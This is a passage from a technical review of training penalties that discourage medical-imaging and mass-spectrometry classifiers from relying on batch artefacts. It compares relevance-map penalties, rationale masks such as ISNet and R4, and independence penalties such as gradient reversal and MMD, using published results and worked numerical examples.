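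With only four blocks per laboratory, such a reversal could easily be chance. If the baseline had been higher for the breast blocks in both laboratories, the ordinary networks would have scored above 50% and DRR would have seemed less useful. Testing in both directions does not remove this problem, because both tests use the same pair of laboratories and so contain the same reversal. The ten networks therefore provide about one independent observation of how artefacts differ between laboratories.

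Simple peak selection achieved nearly all the gain. The linear classifier improved on the ordinary networks by 38.2 points, and DRR added 1.9 more. Per patient, DRR's lead was 1.8 points, or about three of the 183 patients, which is too few to show that it is the better method. The experiment supports restricting a classifier to a few m/z values, but it gives little reason to do so with a penalty on relevance maps. It also casts doubt on IsotopeNet's 12-point lead in the lung and pancreas task, where training and test data could share the same artefacts.

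The most serious problem is that each block held only one tumour type, and the networks were trained and tested on patients from the same four blocks. If preparing the breast blocks left a chemical residue that produced a sharp peak, that peak would appear in the data from both laboratories and predict the label in both. It would also survive the penalty and appear in both laboratories' maps. High accuracy, sparse maps and similar maps across laboratories therefore do not rule out such an artefact. A stronger test would use new blocks that each contain both tumour types.

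### Related sparsity penalties

DRR's closest forerunner is the neural lasso. Ross, Lage and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *The Neural LASSO*, penalised the 1-norm of a gradient with respect to the input, without multiplying by the input. They compared this with an ordinary network and with a 1-norm penalty on the weights. The table shows AUROC and, in brackets, the average number of inputs per example whose gradient was at least a tenth of the largest:

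| Dataset | No penalty | Penalty on weights | Penalty on gradients |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Synthetic | 0.943 (8) | 0.961 (5) | 0.994 (2) |
| Deaths from sepsis | 0.708 (35) | 0.816 (27) | 0.827 (20) |
| Income | 0.905 (35) | 0.910 (15) | 0.910 (9) |
| Newsgroup posts | 0.900 (4,167) | 0.862 (269) | 0.820 (35) |

In the synthetic data, exactly two inputs determined each label, but which two varied between examples. This suits a penalty that works example by example, and the network found the right number of inputs. The penalty did considerable harm in the newsgroup task, which was to distinguish posts about atheism from posts about Christianity. Ross and colleagues conclude that sparsity is a poor assumption for that dataset, presumably because many words each carry a little information. The penalty could do similar harm with a tumour type that differs slightly in many proteins.

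Ross and colleagues also found that penalising the gradient of the sum of the log probabilities worked better than penalising gradients of the probabilities or the log-odds. With two classes, their gradient equals (1 − 2p₁) times the gradient of the log-odds. The factor is 0 when p₁ is 0.5 and close to 1 in magnitude when p₁ is near 0 or 1, so the penalty falls mostly on confident predictions. Etmann and colleagues' reasoning implies that the penalty should work this way. A logit penalty has no factor that depends on confidence. Ross and colleagues' penalty also made the networks' predictions less confident, as one would expect, since it is zero when p₁ is 0.5.

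Erion, Janizek and colleagues (2019), in *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors*, argue that the 1-norm is a poor measure of sparsity. A weight of w on one input has a 1-norm of w. Weights of w/2p on each of p inputs have a 1-norm of only w/2, although they are not sparse at all. A network can therefore lower the penalty by shrinking everything. Their alternative is the Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure inequality. For the average absolute relevance aᵢ of each of n inputs, it is

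G = Σᵢ Σⱼ |aᵢ − aⱼ| / (2n × Σᵢ aᵢ)

G is 0 when all inputs are equally relevant and approaches 1 when one input has all the relevance. Halving every aᵢ leaves it unchanged. In the example above, with 100 baseline bins and one peak, G is 0.01 for the model that uses the baseline and 0.99 for the model that uses the peak. Baseline correction doesn't change these figures, so this penalty would still discourage the network from using the residual baseline, which DRR allows, but it would not discourage the use of an isolated artefact peak. Because the penalty acts on averages over the dataset, it also encourages the network to use the same few inputs for every sample.

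Erion and colleagues tested this penalty on predicting ten-year survival from 118 medical inputs. They trained on 100 patients, used another 100 for validation and repeated the experiment 200 times with new random samples. The Gini penalty gave more accurate and sparser networks than penalties on the weights. A 1-norm penalty on plain gradients did poorly on both accuracy and sparsity. That result does not apply directly to DRR, because DRR multiplies the gradients by the input.

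Neither group tested its penalty on a new batch. Their training and test examples came from the same datasets, so shortcuts would have worked on the test data too. The gains therefore show that sparsity can stop a network from fitting noise when data are scarce, but not that it discourages shortcuts.

Erion and colleagues also replaced the plain gradient with expected gradients, which average gradients along paths between the input and other training examples. This avoids giving an important input zero relevance where the network's output is flat, but it can be slow. In *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks* (2021), expected gradients with 32 reference examples took 1.12 seconds per training step on a large image network, while the paper's own gradient-based method took 0.0086 seconds and used less than a third of the memory. Erion and colleagues found that one reference example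 per input is enough during training, which considerably reduces the computation.

### Penalties for other shapes of signal

Sparsity is only one assumption that a designer can build into a penalty. Proteins that control genes bind to DNA at short patterns, so a sensible map should highlight stretches of at least six or seven letters and not single letters. Tseng, Shrikumar and Kundaje (2020), in *Fourier-transform-based attribution priors improve the interpretability and stability of deep learning models*, split the map into slow and fast oscillations and penalise the fast ones:

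penalty = 1 − Σ wᵢ × m̂ᵢ

Here m̂ᵢ is the share of the map at frequency i. The weight wᵢ is 1 up to a cut-off frequency and less than 1 above it, so a map that contains only slow oscillations has a penalty of 0.

Accuracy rose by only 0.3 to 0.8 percentage points on four datasets, but the maps became much more reproducible. On one dataset, a score for the similarity of maps from networks with different random starting weights rose from 121 to 198. This stability may be more useful than the small gain in accuracy if the aim is to find out which molecules matter.

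The same penalty would be counterproductive for mass spectra. A baseline artefact produces a broad, slowly varying map, which this penalty would favour over a sharp peak. A suitable penalty must therefore account for the shapes of both the likely artefacts and the signal.

A penalty used by Erion and colleagues might suit spectra better. To predict how leukaemia patients' cells respond to drugs, they penalised differences in relevance between genes that interact in a published network. This improved the predictions, while a randomised network gave no benefit. In spectra, one could similarly link the isotope peaks of a peptide, or the peptides of a protein. Such links would be more specific than DRR's squared term, which encourages spreading relevance over any set of bins, including those of a baseline.

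More recent work applies penalties to internal features as well as inputs. In *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) penalise the squared relevance of a chosen concept, such as the background of a bird photograph, inside a network. Unlike DRR, their method needs a person or program to identify the unwanted concept.

### Use in later mass spectrometry work

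Later work on tumour spectra does not seem to have adopted DRR. The Bremen group continued to develop networks for lung cancer, and a review, *Research progress of deep learning applications in mass spectrometry imaging data analysis*, attributes the group's progress to better parameter settings, a new architecture and training data from more types of cancer. DRR's long search for λ and small advantage over peak selection may have discouraged others from using it.

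*Interpreting MALDI imaging data for rare types of ampullary cancer* (Jensen, Lellmann and colleagues, 2026) also aims for sparse relevance maps, but it penalises the 1-norm of the network's weights and computes the maps only after training. The researchers want relevance to fall on a few m/z values and to be consistent between samples, because scattered relevance suggests that a network has learned random patterns. Their network is fully connected, so the objection to sparse weights in convolutional networks does not apply. The maps were sparse and mostly consistent across the three splits of the data, and the researchers describe the weight penalty as crucial to the network's performance.

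The network's benefit over simpler methods is hard to judge from only 19 patients. Balanced accuracy per spectrum was 74% for the network and 73% for logistic regression, but when the researchers combined the spectra of each tissue region, it was 89% for the network and 81% for logistic regression. Differences in m/z alignment or intensity between samples markedly reduced performance, and Jensen and colleagues consider better standardisation across machines critical for building larger datasets.

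In *Multi-Class Cancer Subtyping in Salivary Gland Carcinomas with MALDI Imaging*, Pertzborn, Arolt and colleagues (2022) found the kind of artefact that DRR would miss. They trained a network without a relevance penalty and used DeepLIFT to list the ten most important masses for each of eight classes. Of the 80 entries, 16 were masses that appeared for more than one class. The researchers traced these masses to a measurement artefact and excluded them from the rest of their analysis. Because the artefact consisted of individual masses, a network could have relied on it and still produced a sparse map.

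## Penalising relevance in regions marked as irrelevant

Once someone has identified artefact masses like those in the salivary gland study, a designer can penalise relevance at those positions. This requires a rationale mask, an annotation that marks which parts of an input should or should not matter. The mask adds knowledge that the training data lack, so it can steer the classifier towards the signal even when confounding is complete.

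### Right for the right reasons

Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, penalised gradients inside the mask. Let Aₙᵢ be 1 if input i of example n should be irrelevant and 0 otherwise. Let gₙᵢ be the gradient, with respect to that input, of the sum of the log probabilities of all classes. Training then minimises

total = loss + λ₁ × Σₙ Σᵢ (Aₙᵢ × gₙᵢ)² + λ₂ × Σⱼ θⱼ²

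The last term is ordinary weight decay on the parameters θ. Examples without a mask have A = 0 everywhere, so they add nothing to the middle term.

The penalty shrinks gradients in irrelevant regions and does not reward large ones in relevant regions. Even a relevant input should have a small gradient when an example lies far from the decision boundary, and nobody knows in advance how large the gradient should be. Ross and colleagues also preferred a penalty to deleting the masked inputs because people make mistakes when they draw masks.

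In the worked example with log-odds = x + 2.20 × b, the mask would cover b. For a breast tumour from laboratory A with x = 0.5, the log-odds are 2.7 and the probability of breast cancer is 0.937. The gradient is (1 − 2 × 0.937) × 2.20 = −1.92, which is squared, so this tumour adds 3.7λ₁ to the total. A linear classifier can avoid this penalty and still use the biological signal x only by setting the weight on b to zero. It then classifies 69% of cases correctly, whether or not the link between laboratory and tumour type holds.

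Ross and colleagues tested the idea on small coloured images that two rules classified equally well. One rule was that the four corners had the same colour, and the other was that three pixels at the top all had different colours. Without the penalty, networks consistently learned the corner rule. When the corners were marked as irrelevant and relevance there was penalised, they learned the other rule. This required marking the corners in about 1,000 images, or 5% of the data, but 50 marked images were enough when every training step included some of them.

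A second test, Decoy MNIST, used handwritten digits with a grey square in a random corner. The square's shade depended on the digit in the training data but was random in the test data. Test accuracy was 96% without the squares and 55% with them. Ross and colleagues report that the penalty overcame the shortcut.

They also proposed a procedure for when nobody can supply a mask. They train a network, mask the inputs with the largest gradients, train another network with that mask, and repeat until accuracy collapses. On the coloured images, the second network learned the second rule and the third did no better than guessing. An expert can then choose among the accurate networks. With the breast and ovarian tissue blocks, this might produce one classifier that relies on a protein and another that relies on a residue from preparation, though someone would still have to work out which was which.

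### Relevance-guided training on brain MRI

Alzheimer's disease should be visible inside the brain, which suggests an obvious mask. Tinauer, Heber and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretable brain disease classification and relevance-guided deep learning*, trained networks on 264 scans of 128 patients and 378 scans of 290 healthy controls. Their mask M is 1 inside the brain and 0 outside, and R is an LRP map that follows only positive contributions:

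total = loss − Σᵢ Rᵢ × Mᵢ

The total relevance in such a map is fixed, so raising the relevance inside the brain lowers it outside. The image stays intact, which could be an advantage over skull-stripping. *Skull-stripping induces shortcut learning in MRI-based Alzheimer's disease classification* (2025) argues that skull-stripping can itself create a shortcut.

The researchers compared ordinary networks on whole scans, ordinary networks on skull-stripped scans, and relevance-guided networks on whole scans. They did this with the scans in their original position and after two kinds of alignment to a standard brain. The balanced accuracies were:

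| Alignment | Whole scan | Skull-stripped | Whole scan, relevance-guided |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 71.3% | 77.7% | 80.7% |
| Linear | 74.3% | 79.5% | 86.2% |
| Nonlinear | 77.6% | 82.1% | 83.5% |

The guided networks did best in every row, and their maps concentrated on tissue next to the fluid-filled ventricles. But logistic regression on brain, grey matter and ventricle volumes reached 82.0%. The best guided network scored only 4.2 points higher, and results typically varied by three to six points between parts of the data.

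All the scans came from one scanner, and Tinauer and colleagues chose and scored the networks by cross-validation without a separate test set. The gain is therefore little evidence of how the networks would perform on new batches. Patients and controls also came from different studies, so a slow change in the scanner could have been linked to the diagnosis. A brain mask would not stop a network from using that change if it also affected the brain tissue.

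### ISNet and chest X-rays from other hospitals

Bassi, Dertkigil and Cavalli (2022), in *Improving deep neural network generalization and robustness to background bias*, did test a mask on data from outside the training sources. Their method, ISNet, uses background relevance minimisation: training penalises LRP relevance outside a marked foreground, such as the lungs. The penalty for one map works as follows:

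1. Take the absolute value of every relevance score, because evidence against a class counts too.
2. Divide by the average score in the foreground, so that shrinking the whole map brings no benefit.
3. Set the foreground to zero.
4. Combine the remaining scores into a single number, r, somewhere between their average and their maximum. Leaning towards the maximum catches small artefacts that an average would dilute.
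5. With the usual setting, charge ln(1 + r). This is 0 for a clean background and 0.69 when r is 1, meaning that the background score equals the foreground average.

A second term keeps the total foreground relevance within a normal range, so the map can neither vanish nor explode.

ISNet applies the penalty to a map for every class, because a network could otherwise use the background to lower the logits of the losing classes, which would not show on the winning class's map. DRR also misses this influence. Training time for ISNet grows with the number of classes. Adding the maps together would be quicker, but *Faster ISNet for Background Bias Mitigation on Deep Neural Networks* explains that positive relevance for one class can cancel negative relevance for another. One of its solutions is to map the log-odds of the class with the lowest logit, which depend on all the logits. A single map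 of the log-odds would therefore be enough for classifying breast against ovarian cancer.

Bassi and colleagues first added a triangle, square or circle to the background of each image, depending on its class. They tested the networks with the same shapes, without shapes, and with shapes that pointed to the wrong class. The scores are F1, which combines the share of positive calls that are correct with the share of true cases found, averaged over the classes:

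| Penalty | Dogs: same / none / wrong | Chest X-rays: same / none / wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.93 / 0.42 / 0.07 | 0.78 / 0.43 / 0.20 |
| Gradients (Ross and colleagues) | 0.85 / 0.55 / 0.30 | 0.46 / 0.46 / 0.43 |
| Grad-CAM maps | 0.94 / 0.45 / 0.10 | 0.41 / 0.31 / 0.22 |
| Input times gradient | 0.55 / 0.55 / 0.55 | 0.54 / 0.54 / 0.42 |
| LRP (ISNet) | 0.55 / 0.55 / 0.55 | 0.78 / 0.78 / 0.78 |

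The shapes had no effect on ISNet's scores. Penalising input times gradient worked as well as ISNet on the dogs, where the network had 19 layers, but not on the X-rays, where it had 121. Basic LRP is the same as input times gradient in ReLU networks, so ISNet's advantage probably comes from the small ε in its LRP rule, which reduces noise in deep networks, or from its special rule for the first layer.

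The researchers then trained networks without added shapes and tested them on X-rays from other hospitals. For tuberculosis, all the positive training images came from one collection and all the healthy ones from another, so confounding was complete. The F1 scores were:

| Method | COVID-19, outside sources | Tuberculosis, training sources | Tuberculosis, outside source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
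| Ordinary network | 0.546 | above 0.985 | 0.566 |
| Lungs cut out before classification | 0.645 | 0.955 | 0.576 |
| Gradient penalty | 0.550 | 0.839 | 0.663 |
| ISNet | 0.773 | 0.974 | 0.738 |

This is better evidence than the brain MRI study's, because the shortcut could not help in the same way at the new hospitals. For tuberculosis, choosing by scores on the training sources would have selected the ordinary network, which did worst of the four elsewhere.

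ISNet's score for tuberculosis still fell from 0.974 to 0.738. Differences between patients or machines may explain some of the fall, but the lungs themselves can also carry traces of the source. A classifier trained on cut-out lungs, with the background completely removed, was barely better than the ordinary one on outside tuberculosis images. Bassi and colleagues suggest that it may have learned from the outline of the cut-out, much as networks seem to have done with skull-stripped brains.

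### Flat at the training points, steep between them

The gradient penalty acts only at the training examples. In the worked example, b is +1 or −1 at all of them, and the penalty does not restrict what the network computes in between. Suppose the network learns

log-odds = x + 1.1 × (3b − b³)

The gradient with respect to b is 3.3 × (1 − b²), which is zero at both +1 and −1, so the penalty is also zero. But the last term still equals +2.20 in laboratory A and −2.20 in laboratory B, as in the best training rule, so the classifier still gets only 4.5% of misaligned cases right.

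A ReLU network can do the same with a ramp that rises between the two baselines and is flat on either side. Input times gradient is also zero on the flat parts, so DRR has this weakness too.

In *Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations*, Heo, Piratla and colleagues (2023) produced this failure in a small network with two inputs, one of them masked. The decision boundary ran in the desired direction at every training point but curved in between. Strong weight decay straightened it, because a smooth function cannot be flat at two nearby points and still change much between them. Heo and colleagues also proved, in a simplified setting, that the gradient penalty needs such smoothing to work everywhere. But weight decay also smooths the response to the signal.

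Weight decay may explain some of the success of mask methods. In *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution*, Ghitu, Wicker and Piratla (2025) found that the older methods' worst-group accuracy on a version of Decoy MNIST hardly depended on how many examples had masks when weight decay was kept at its tuned strength. Worst-group accuracy fell quickly when they changed the weight decay. They suspect that weight decay was mainly responsible for the results of many earlier experiments, or was at least necessary for them.

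### Perturbing the masked inputs

Instead of measuring the slope at one point, training can change the masked inputs and require the classification to stay correct. Heo and colleagues minimise

total = loss(x) + α × max loss(x + m × ε), where every |εᵢ| ≤ κ

The mask m is 1 for irrelevant inputs, so only these change, each by at most κ. In the curved example, κ = 2 lets b move from one laboratory's value to the other's, which changes the log-odds by 4.4 and exposes the shortcut. With κ = 0.1, the log-odds change by only 0.03.

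Finding the worst perturbation exactly is usually too hard, so Heo and colleagues tried three approximations. Avg-Ex averages the loss over random perturbations. PGD-Ex searches for the worst perturbation by taking small steps that increase the loss while staying within the allowed range, but it can miss the worst case. IBP-Ex calculates bounds on the logits by passing intervals through the network.

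The tiny network from the discussion of relevance maps shows how the intervals work. Suppose the tumour peak stays at 2 and the masked background varies from 0 to 2. Then h₁ lies between 2 and 6, h₂ between 2 and 4, and h₃ stays at 0. The logit, 3h₁ − h₂ + 2h₃, lies between 3 × 2 − 4 = 2 and 3 × 6 − 2 = 16. Training uses the lower bound for the correct class and the upper bound for the others, so a breast tumour now counts as having a breast logit of 2 instead of 9. The network must depend less on the background to raise the lower bound.

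These bounds happen to be exact. In deeper networks they become too wide, because the method lets every unit take its worst value at once, even when no single input could cause that. Heo and colleagues recommend IBP-Ex only for networks with fewer than four layers.

Perturbations also work less well when the mask covers many inputs. Suppose D masked inputs each equal the label, and one relevant input equals the label plus noise of variance 1/K. If training adds random noise to the masked inputs, as in Avg-Ex, linear regression gives the masked inputs a combined weight of D / (D + K). With 10,000 baseline bins and K = 100, that weight is 99%. The noise differs from bin to bin and averages out, so the classifier can still recover the shortcut from the mean of the bins, and perturbation is unlikely to work well against a baseline artefact.

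Combining perturbations with the gradient penalty helped most when the mask was large. Heo and colleagues used a harder version of Decoy MNIST in which the decoy filled half the image, photographs of leaves to classify as healthy or infected, and skin lesions with coloured patches as the shortcut. The worst-group accuracies were:

| Method | Decoy digits | Leaves | Skin lesions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
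| No mask | 10.5% | 54.8% | 55.9% |
| Gradient penalty | 46.2% | 68.2% | 60.2% |
| Avg-Ex | 19.5% | 64.5% | 55.2% |
| PGD-Ex | 51.4% | 78.5% | 64.4% |
| IBP-Ex | 47.6% | 73.8% | 64.2% |
| PGD-Ex with gradient penalty | 95.8% | 76.7% | 67.5% |
| IBP-Ex with gradient penalty | 95.0% | 80.1% | 65.2% |

On the digit images, the gradient penalty alone suppressed the response to both the decoy and the digit. IBP-Ex alone kept the response to the digit but left too much of the response to the decoy.

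### R4

Ghitu and colleagues apply the worst-case idea to the gradient itself. Their method, R4 ("robustly right for the right reasons"), minimises

total = loss + λ × max ‖m × ∇f(x + m × ξ)‖, over all ξ with ‖ξ‖ ≤ ε

Here f is the network's output and ∇f is its gradient. The penalty is low only if the masked gradient is small throughout a neighbourhood of each training example. In the curved example, a neighbourhood of radius 1 around b = 1 reaches b = 0, where the gradient is 3.3, so the shortcut now incurs a penalty. A ReLU ramp could still avoid the penalty if its flat part extended beyond the neighbourhood.

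R4 has three versions. Rand-R4 samples random points in the neighbourhood, Adv-R4 searches for the worst point by gradient steps, and Cert-R4 bounds the gradient with intervals. The paper reports these worst-group accuracies, using a version of the decoy digits closer to the original:

| Method | Decoy digits | Decoy skin images | Skin lesions | Leaves |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No mask | 22.4% | 48.4% | 51.7% | 52.5% |
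| Gradient penalty | 85.4% | 68.3% | 63.0% | 64.8% |
| IBP-Ex with gradient penalty | 88.1% | 70.1% | 70.9% | 76.0% |
| Rand-R4 | 88.9% | 69.5% | 78.2% | 66.5% |
| Adv-R4 | 89.5% | 70.5% | 66.7% | 79.2% |
| Cert-R4 | 94.7% | 78.1% | 71.5% | 82.3% |

Cert-R4 performed best on three of the four datasets. Some of the other differences are uncertain. For example, Rand-R4's result on leaves had a standard deviation of 29 points between runs. Ghitu and colleagues report 20% fewer misclassifications overall than the best earlier methods.

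R4 can work with masks on only 20% of the training examples. On the decoy digits, Cert-R4's performance barely fell until no masks were left. The accuracy of the masks mattered more than their number. Masks that were too small did little harm, but enlarged masks did the most because they also suppressed the signal. Cert-R4 lost much of its accuracy, however, when the researchers added or removed network layers.

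These comparisons cover artefacts that someone had already found and marked. The leaf images in Heo and colleagues' test came from the same source as the training images, with a constant colour in place of the background. This shows whether a network ignores the background, but not how it performs in a new laboratory. Ghitu and colleagues warn that when data contain several shortcuts, suppressing some can increase reliance on the rest. For example, a network that cannot use a matrix ion might rely on the baseline instead.

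### When maps improve more than behaviour

Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, tested whether better agreement with a mask means less reliance on a shortcut. They pasted pictures of clothing onto photographic backgrounds and trained networks to recognise the clothing, with 20,000 training images per dataset. The mask marked the clothing. They added one of three shortcuts:

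- a coloured square in the upper left corner
- a type of background that matched the class
- a colour cast over the whole image

The shortcut matched the class in 50%, 80% or 95% of training images. A fourth dataset had no shortcut. In the main test set, the shortcut matched the class in 10% of images, the rate expected by chance with ten classes.

The researchers compared two ways of using the mask. The first added altered copies of the training images. "Sufficiency" added copies with only the clothing visible, and "uncertainty" added copies with the clothing covered and trained the network to give every class the same probability on them. The second constrained the gradient map. "Invariance" penalised the share of the map outside the clothing, and "alignment" rewarded similarity between the map and the mask. A fifth option combined all four methods. The researchers trained a convolutional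 network from scratch and a pretrained transformer, a network that relates different parts of an image to one another.

The average gains were very different:

| Use of the mask | Largest average gain in accuracy | Effect on the maps |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Changing the training images | 4.8 points | modest or inconsistent |
| Penalising the maps | 1.6 points | up to 14 points more relevance on the clothing |

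Even these gains are a best case, because Dembinsky and colleagues chose the penalty weight that gave the highest accuracy on the test set with random shortcuts. Someone without such data could not choose the weight this way.

The results depended heavily on the type and strength of the shortcut. No method helped much when the shortcut was absent or weak. Sufficiency helped most with the square and the background, mainly when the shortcut was strong. It often reduced accuracy on test data where the shortcut still worked, as expected if the network had stopped using it. Its gains were smaller and less regular with the colour cast. Cutting out the clothing removes a square or a background but leaves the tint on the clothing. Penalising the maps was more competitive there, though the gains remained small. Uncertainty rarely helped, and combining all four methods did not reliably combine their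 benefits.

To see what the networks had learned, the researchers tested them on the clothing alone and the shortcut alone. They subtracted accuracy on the shortcut from accuracy on the clothing, so a positive score means that the network recognises the clothing better. The ordinary convolutional network had a negative score for the square at every strength. For backgrounds and colour casts, it relied more on the shortcut than the clothing mainly when the link was strong. Sufficiency shifted reliance towards the clothing most consistently for squares and strongly linked backgrounds. The two map penalties had smaller and less regular effects. The transformer's results were similar overall, with less room for improvement.

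The maps improved most when they were computed with methods related to the plain gradient, which the penalties had used in training. They improved less with methods that cover parts of the image and measure the change in the output. This suggests that the penalties changed the appearance of gradient-based maps more than they changed the network's behaviour.

Dembinsky and colleagues also measured fidelity, which is how well a map identifies the pixels that the network depends on. They removed pixels from most to least relevant, then in the reverse order, and compared how soon the classification changed. With the strongest background shortcut, sufficiency raised accuracy and reliance on the clothing, but fidelity fell for all six types of map. With the strongest square, the combined method improved accuracy, reliance and maps, but fidelity fell again. The maps had shifted towards the clothing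 more than the network had. A network that relies on the square can have a map with high fidelity, because the map correctly points to the square.

The benchmark is not enough evidence to reject every relevance penalty. It used plain gradients at the training points, which leaves a gap that R4 addresses, and only the correct class's map, which leaves another that ISNet closes by mapping all classes. These differences may explain why ISNet achieved much larger gains. The benchmark's images were also artificial, and the researchers call for tests on natural shortcuts, especially in medicine.

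In *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*, Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2019) found that training with masks improved accuracy when the test data differed from the training data. But networks whose saliency maps moved closer to the expert's mask did not consistently generalise better, so the masks may have helped for reasons other than the corrected maps.

Dembinsky and colleagues cite work in which people deliberately manipulated a network's map, by altering the inputs or the training, without a matching change in what the network did. Penalising the map can also produce a clean map while the network is still using the shortcut. Bassi and colleagues found this with Grad-CAM penalties, which could remove the background from the map while the background still influenced the output. After training with any such penalty, a clean map of the same type is weak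 evidence that the network no longer uses the shortcut. Misaligned cases or altered backgrounds provide a better test.

### Artefacts that cover the signal

A mask works well for an artefact with a known location, such as a hospital tag or a matrix ion at a known m/z value. If the location is the same in every sample and contains no signal, deleting those inputs is simpler and more certain than penalising them. The penalty is more useful when the artefact's location varies between samples or the edges of the mask are uncertain.

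Viviano and colleagues suggest that the cause of poor generalisation may not always be confined to one part of the image. A stain colour or a scanner's noise texture affects the tissue as well as the background. In the photoacoustic study, the device's artefacts were spread through the tissue, so a mask around the tissue would not have removed them.

A raised baseline remains in the tumour peak even when the background is masked. In the earlier example of a suppressor variable, the peak has height x₁ = s + b and the background next to it has height x₂ = b, so the mask leaves the classifier with only x₁. If s is the tumour signal from the worked example, using x₁ alone is the rule with a weight of 1.00 on the batch, which scored 62% on a balanced table and 37% on a reversed one. That is better than the unpenalised rule, but subtracting the background would give 69% on both, and the mask prevents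 the classifier from doing so. Masking the peak as well would remove the signal.

One alternative is to perturb the spectrum in the shape of the artefact. Adding the same amount to x₁ and x₂ leaves x₁ − x₂ unchanged, so training the classifier to resist such changes favours the one that subtracts the baseline. This perturbation also avoids the averaging problem, because it shifts the whole baseline together instead of each bin separately. The designer must know the artefact's shape, but does not need to separate it from the signal by position.

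## Penalties that make internal features independent of the batch

An independence penalty is a training term that discourages the embedding from carrying information about the batch. Unlike a rationale mask or an artefact-shaped perturbation, it needs only batch labels, such as the name of the laboratory that measured each spectrum. It can therefore act on artefacts that nobody has described, including those that cover the signal.

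### Gradient reversal

Gradient reversal, which Yaroslav Ganin and Victor Lempitsky introduced in 2015, adds a second classifier to the network. Both classifiers read the same embedding, but one predicts the label and the other predicts the batch. Müller and Berens (2026), in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging*, write the objective for the encoder, the layers that compute the embedding, as

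total = label loss − λ × batch loss

The minus sign means that the encoder's total falls when the batch classifier does badly. A training step works as follows:

1. The encoder computes the embedding, and both classifiers make their predictions.
2. Each classifier changes its own parameters to lower its own loss.
3. The gradient of the label loss passes back into the encoder unchanged.
4. The gradient of the batch loss changes sign on its way into the encoder, which therefore changes in the direction that raises the batch loss.

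Suppose the embedding is a single feature with a value of 1 for a spectrum from laboratory A, and the batch classifier's log-odds for laboratory A are twice the feature. The classifier gives laboratory A a probability of 0.88, so its loss is 0.13. The gradient of this loss with respect to the feature is −0.24, so an ordinary training step would raise the feature and make the laboratory easier to recognise. Reversal changes the gradient to +0.24 (with λ = 1), so the step lowers the feature instead.

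With two equally common batches, a batch classifier that can only guess has a loss of ln 2 ≈ 0.69. A loss at that value shows that this classifier cannot predict the batch from the embedding, but another might, so the embedding needs testing with a new probe after training. If the batch classifier is always wrong, the embedding still contains batch information, because reversing the classifier's answers recovers the batch.

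*Deep learning-based unlearning of dataset bias for MRI harmonisation and confound removal* (Dinsdale, Jenkinson and Namburete, 2021) reports that networks can learn to discard information about the scanner during training and still predict age and segment brain scans well. Rahbar's segmentation network, by contrast, failed when, after training, he deleted the site directions at every depth. The difference may arise because a network that is still training can adjust its other features as the site information disappears.

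### Three measures of dependence

A designer can also penalise dependence directly. Müller and Berens divide the embedding into two parts, u and v. One linear classifier predicts the label from u and another predicts the batch from v. Training minimises

average of the two losses + λ × D(u, v)

where D measures how strongly u and v depend on each other. The batch information has a place in v, and the penalty discourages it from appearing in u as well.

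Distance correlation is high when samples that lie far apart in u also tend to lie far apart in v. The calculation starts with a table of the distances in u between all pairs of N samples. Subtracting the mean of each row and column and adding back the overall mean gives a table A. The same steps for v give a table B. Then

dCov(u, v) = √(Σᵢⱼ Aᵢⱼ Bᵢⱼ / N²)

D(u, v) = dCov(u, v) / √(dCov(u, u) × dCov(v, v))

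If D is zero, u and v are independent, with no linear or nonlinear link, although an estimate from a finite sample is rarely exactly zero. If u and v each take two equally common values, D equals the absolute value of φ. *Parkinson's Disease Recognition Using Decorrelated Convolutional Neural Networks* applies a penalty of this kind to scanner bias in functional MRI. It reports that training was more stable with more samples per step, and that very large values of λ made training unstable and classification poor.

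Mutual information compares how often values of u and v occur together with how often they would do so if they were independent:

MI(u, v) = average of ln( p(u, v) / (p(u) × p(v)) )

It too is zero only under independence. The probabilities are unknown, so a method called MINE (mutual information neural estimation) trains an extra network, T, to give high scores to real pairs and low scores to shuffled pairs, which combine u from one sample with v from another:

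estimate = mean of T over real pairs − ln(mean of e^T over shuffled pairs)

The formula gives a lower bound on the mutual information. An estimate of zero can therefore mean independence, or just that T is not good enough yet.

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares two sets of vectors using a kernel k, a similarity score that is 1 for identical vectors and close to 0 for distant ones:

D = mean k within the first set + mean k within the second − 2 × mean k between the sets

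The squared maximum mean discrepancy, D, measures how much two sets differ, and the sets are often the embeddings from two batches. It adds the average similarity within each set and subtracts twice the average similarity between the sets, where a kernel k gives the similarity of two points. If a feature is always +1 in laboratory A and −1 in laboratory B, and k is e^(−d²/2) at distance d, then D = 1 + 1 − 2 × 0.135 = 1.73. With a suitable kernel, a value of zero would mean that the two sets have the same distribution, so the embedding does not reveal the laboratory.

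Müller and Berens apply this formula to u and v instead, which changes what a penalty of zero means. If u and v were copies of each other, their distributions would match and the penalty would be about zero, even though each would completely determine the other. The penalty can therefore be near zero when both parts of the embedding contain batch information.

### Why full independence can destroy the signal

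Laboratory A in the partly confounded table measured 80 breast and 20 ovarian tumours, and laboratory B measured 20 and 80. If a classifier's predictions are independent of the laboratory, it must call the same share of tumours "breast" in both:

| Classifier | Called breast in A | Called breast in B | Fewest possible errors in A | Fewest possible errors in B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Perfect | 80 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
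| Independent of laboratory | 50 | 50 | 30 | 30 |
| Independent of laboratory | 80 | 80 | 0 | 60 |

A perfect classifier breaks the independence requirement because tumour type is correlated with laboratory. If a classifier labels the same proportion q of tumours as positive in both laboratories, its error rate is at least |0.8 − q| in laboratory A and |q − 0.2| in laboratory B. These add up to at least 0.6, so no independent classifier can exceed 70% accuracy on these tumours. Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, proved the general rule that the error rates of two groups must add up to at least the difference between their shares of positive cases. They were studying fairness between demographic groups, but the proof applies equally to laboratories. Under complete confounding, the error rates add up to at least 1, so an independent classifier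 does no better than guessing.

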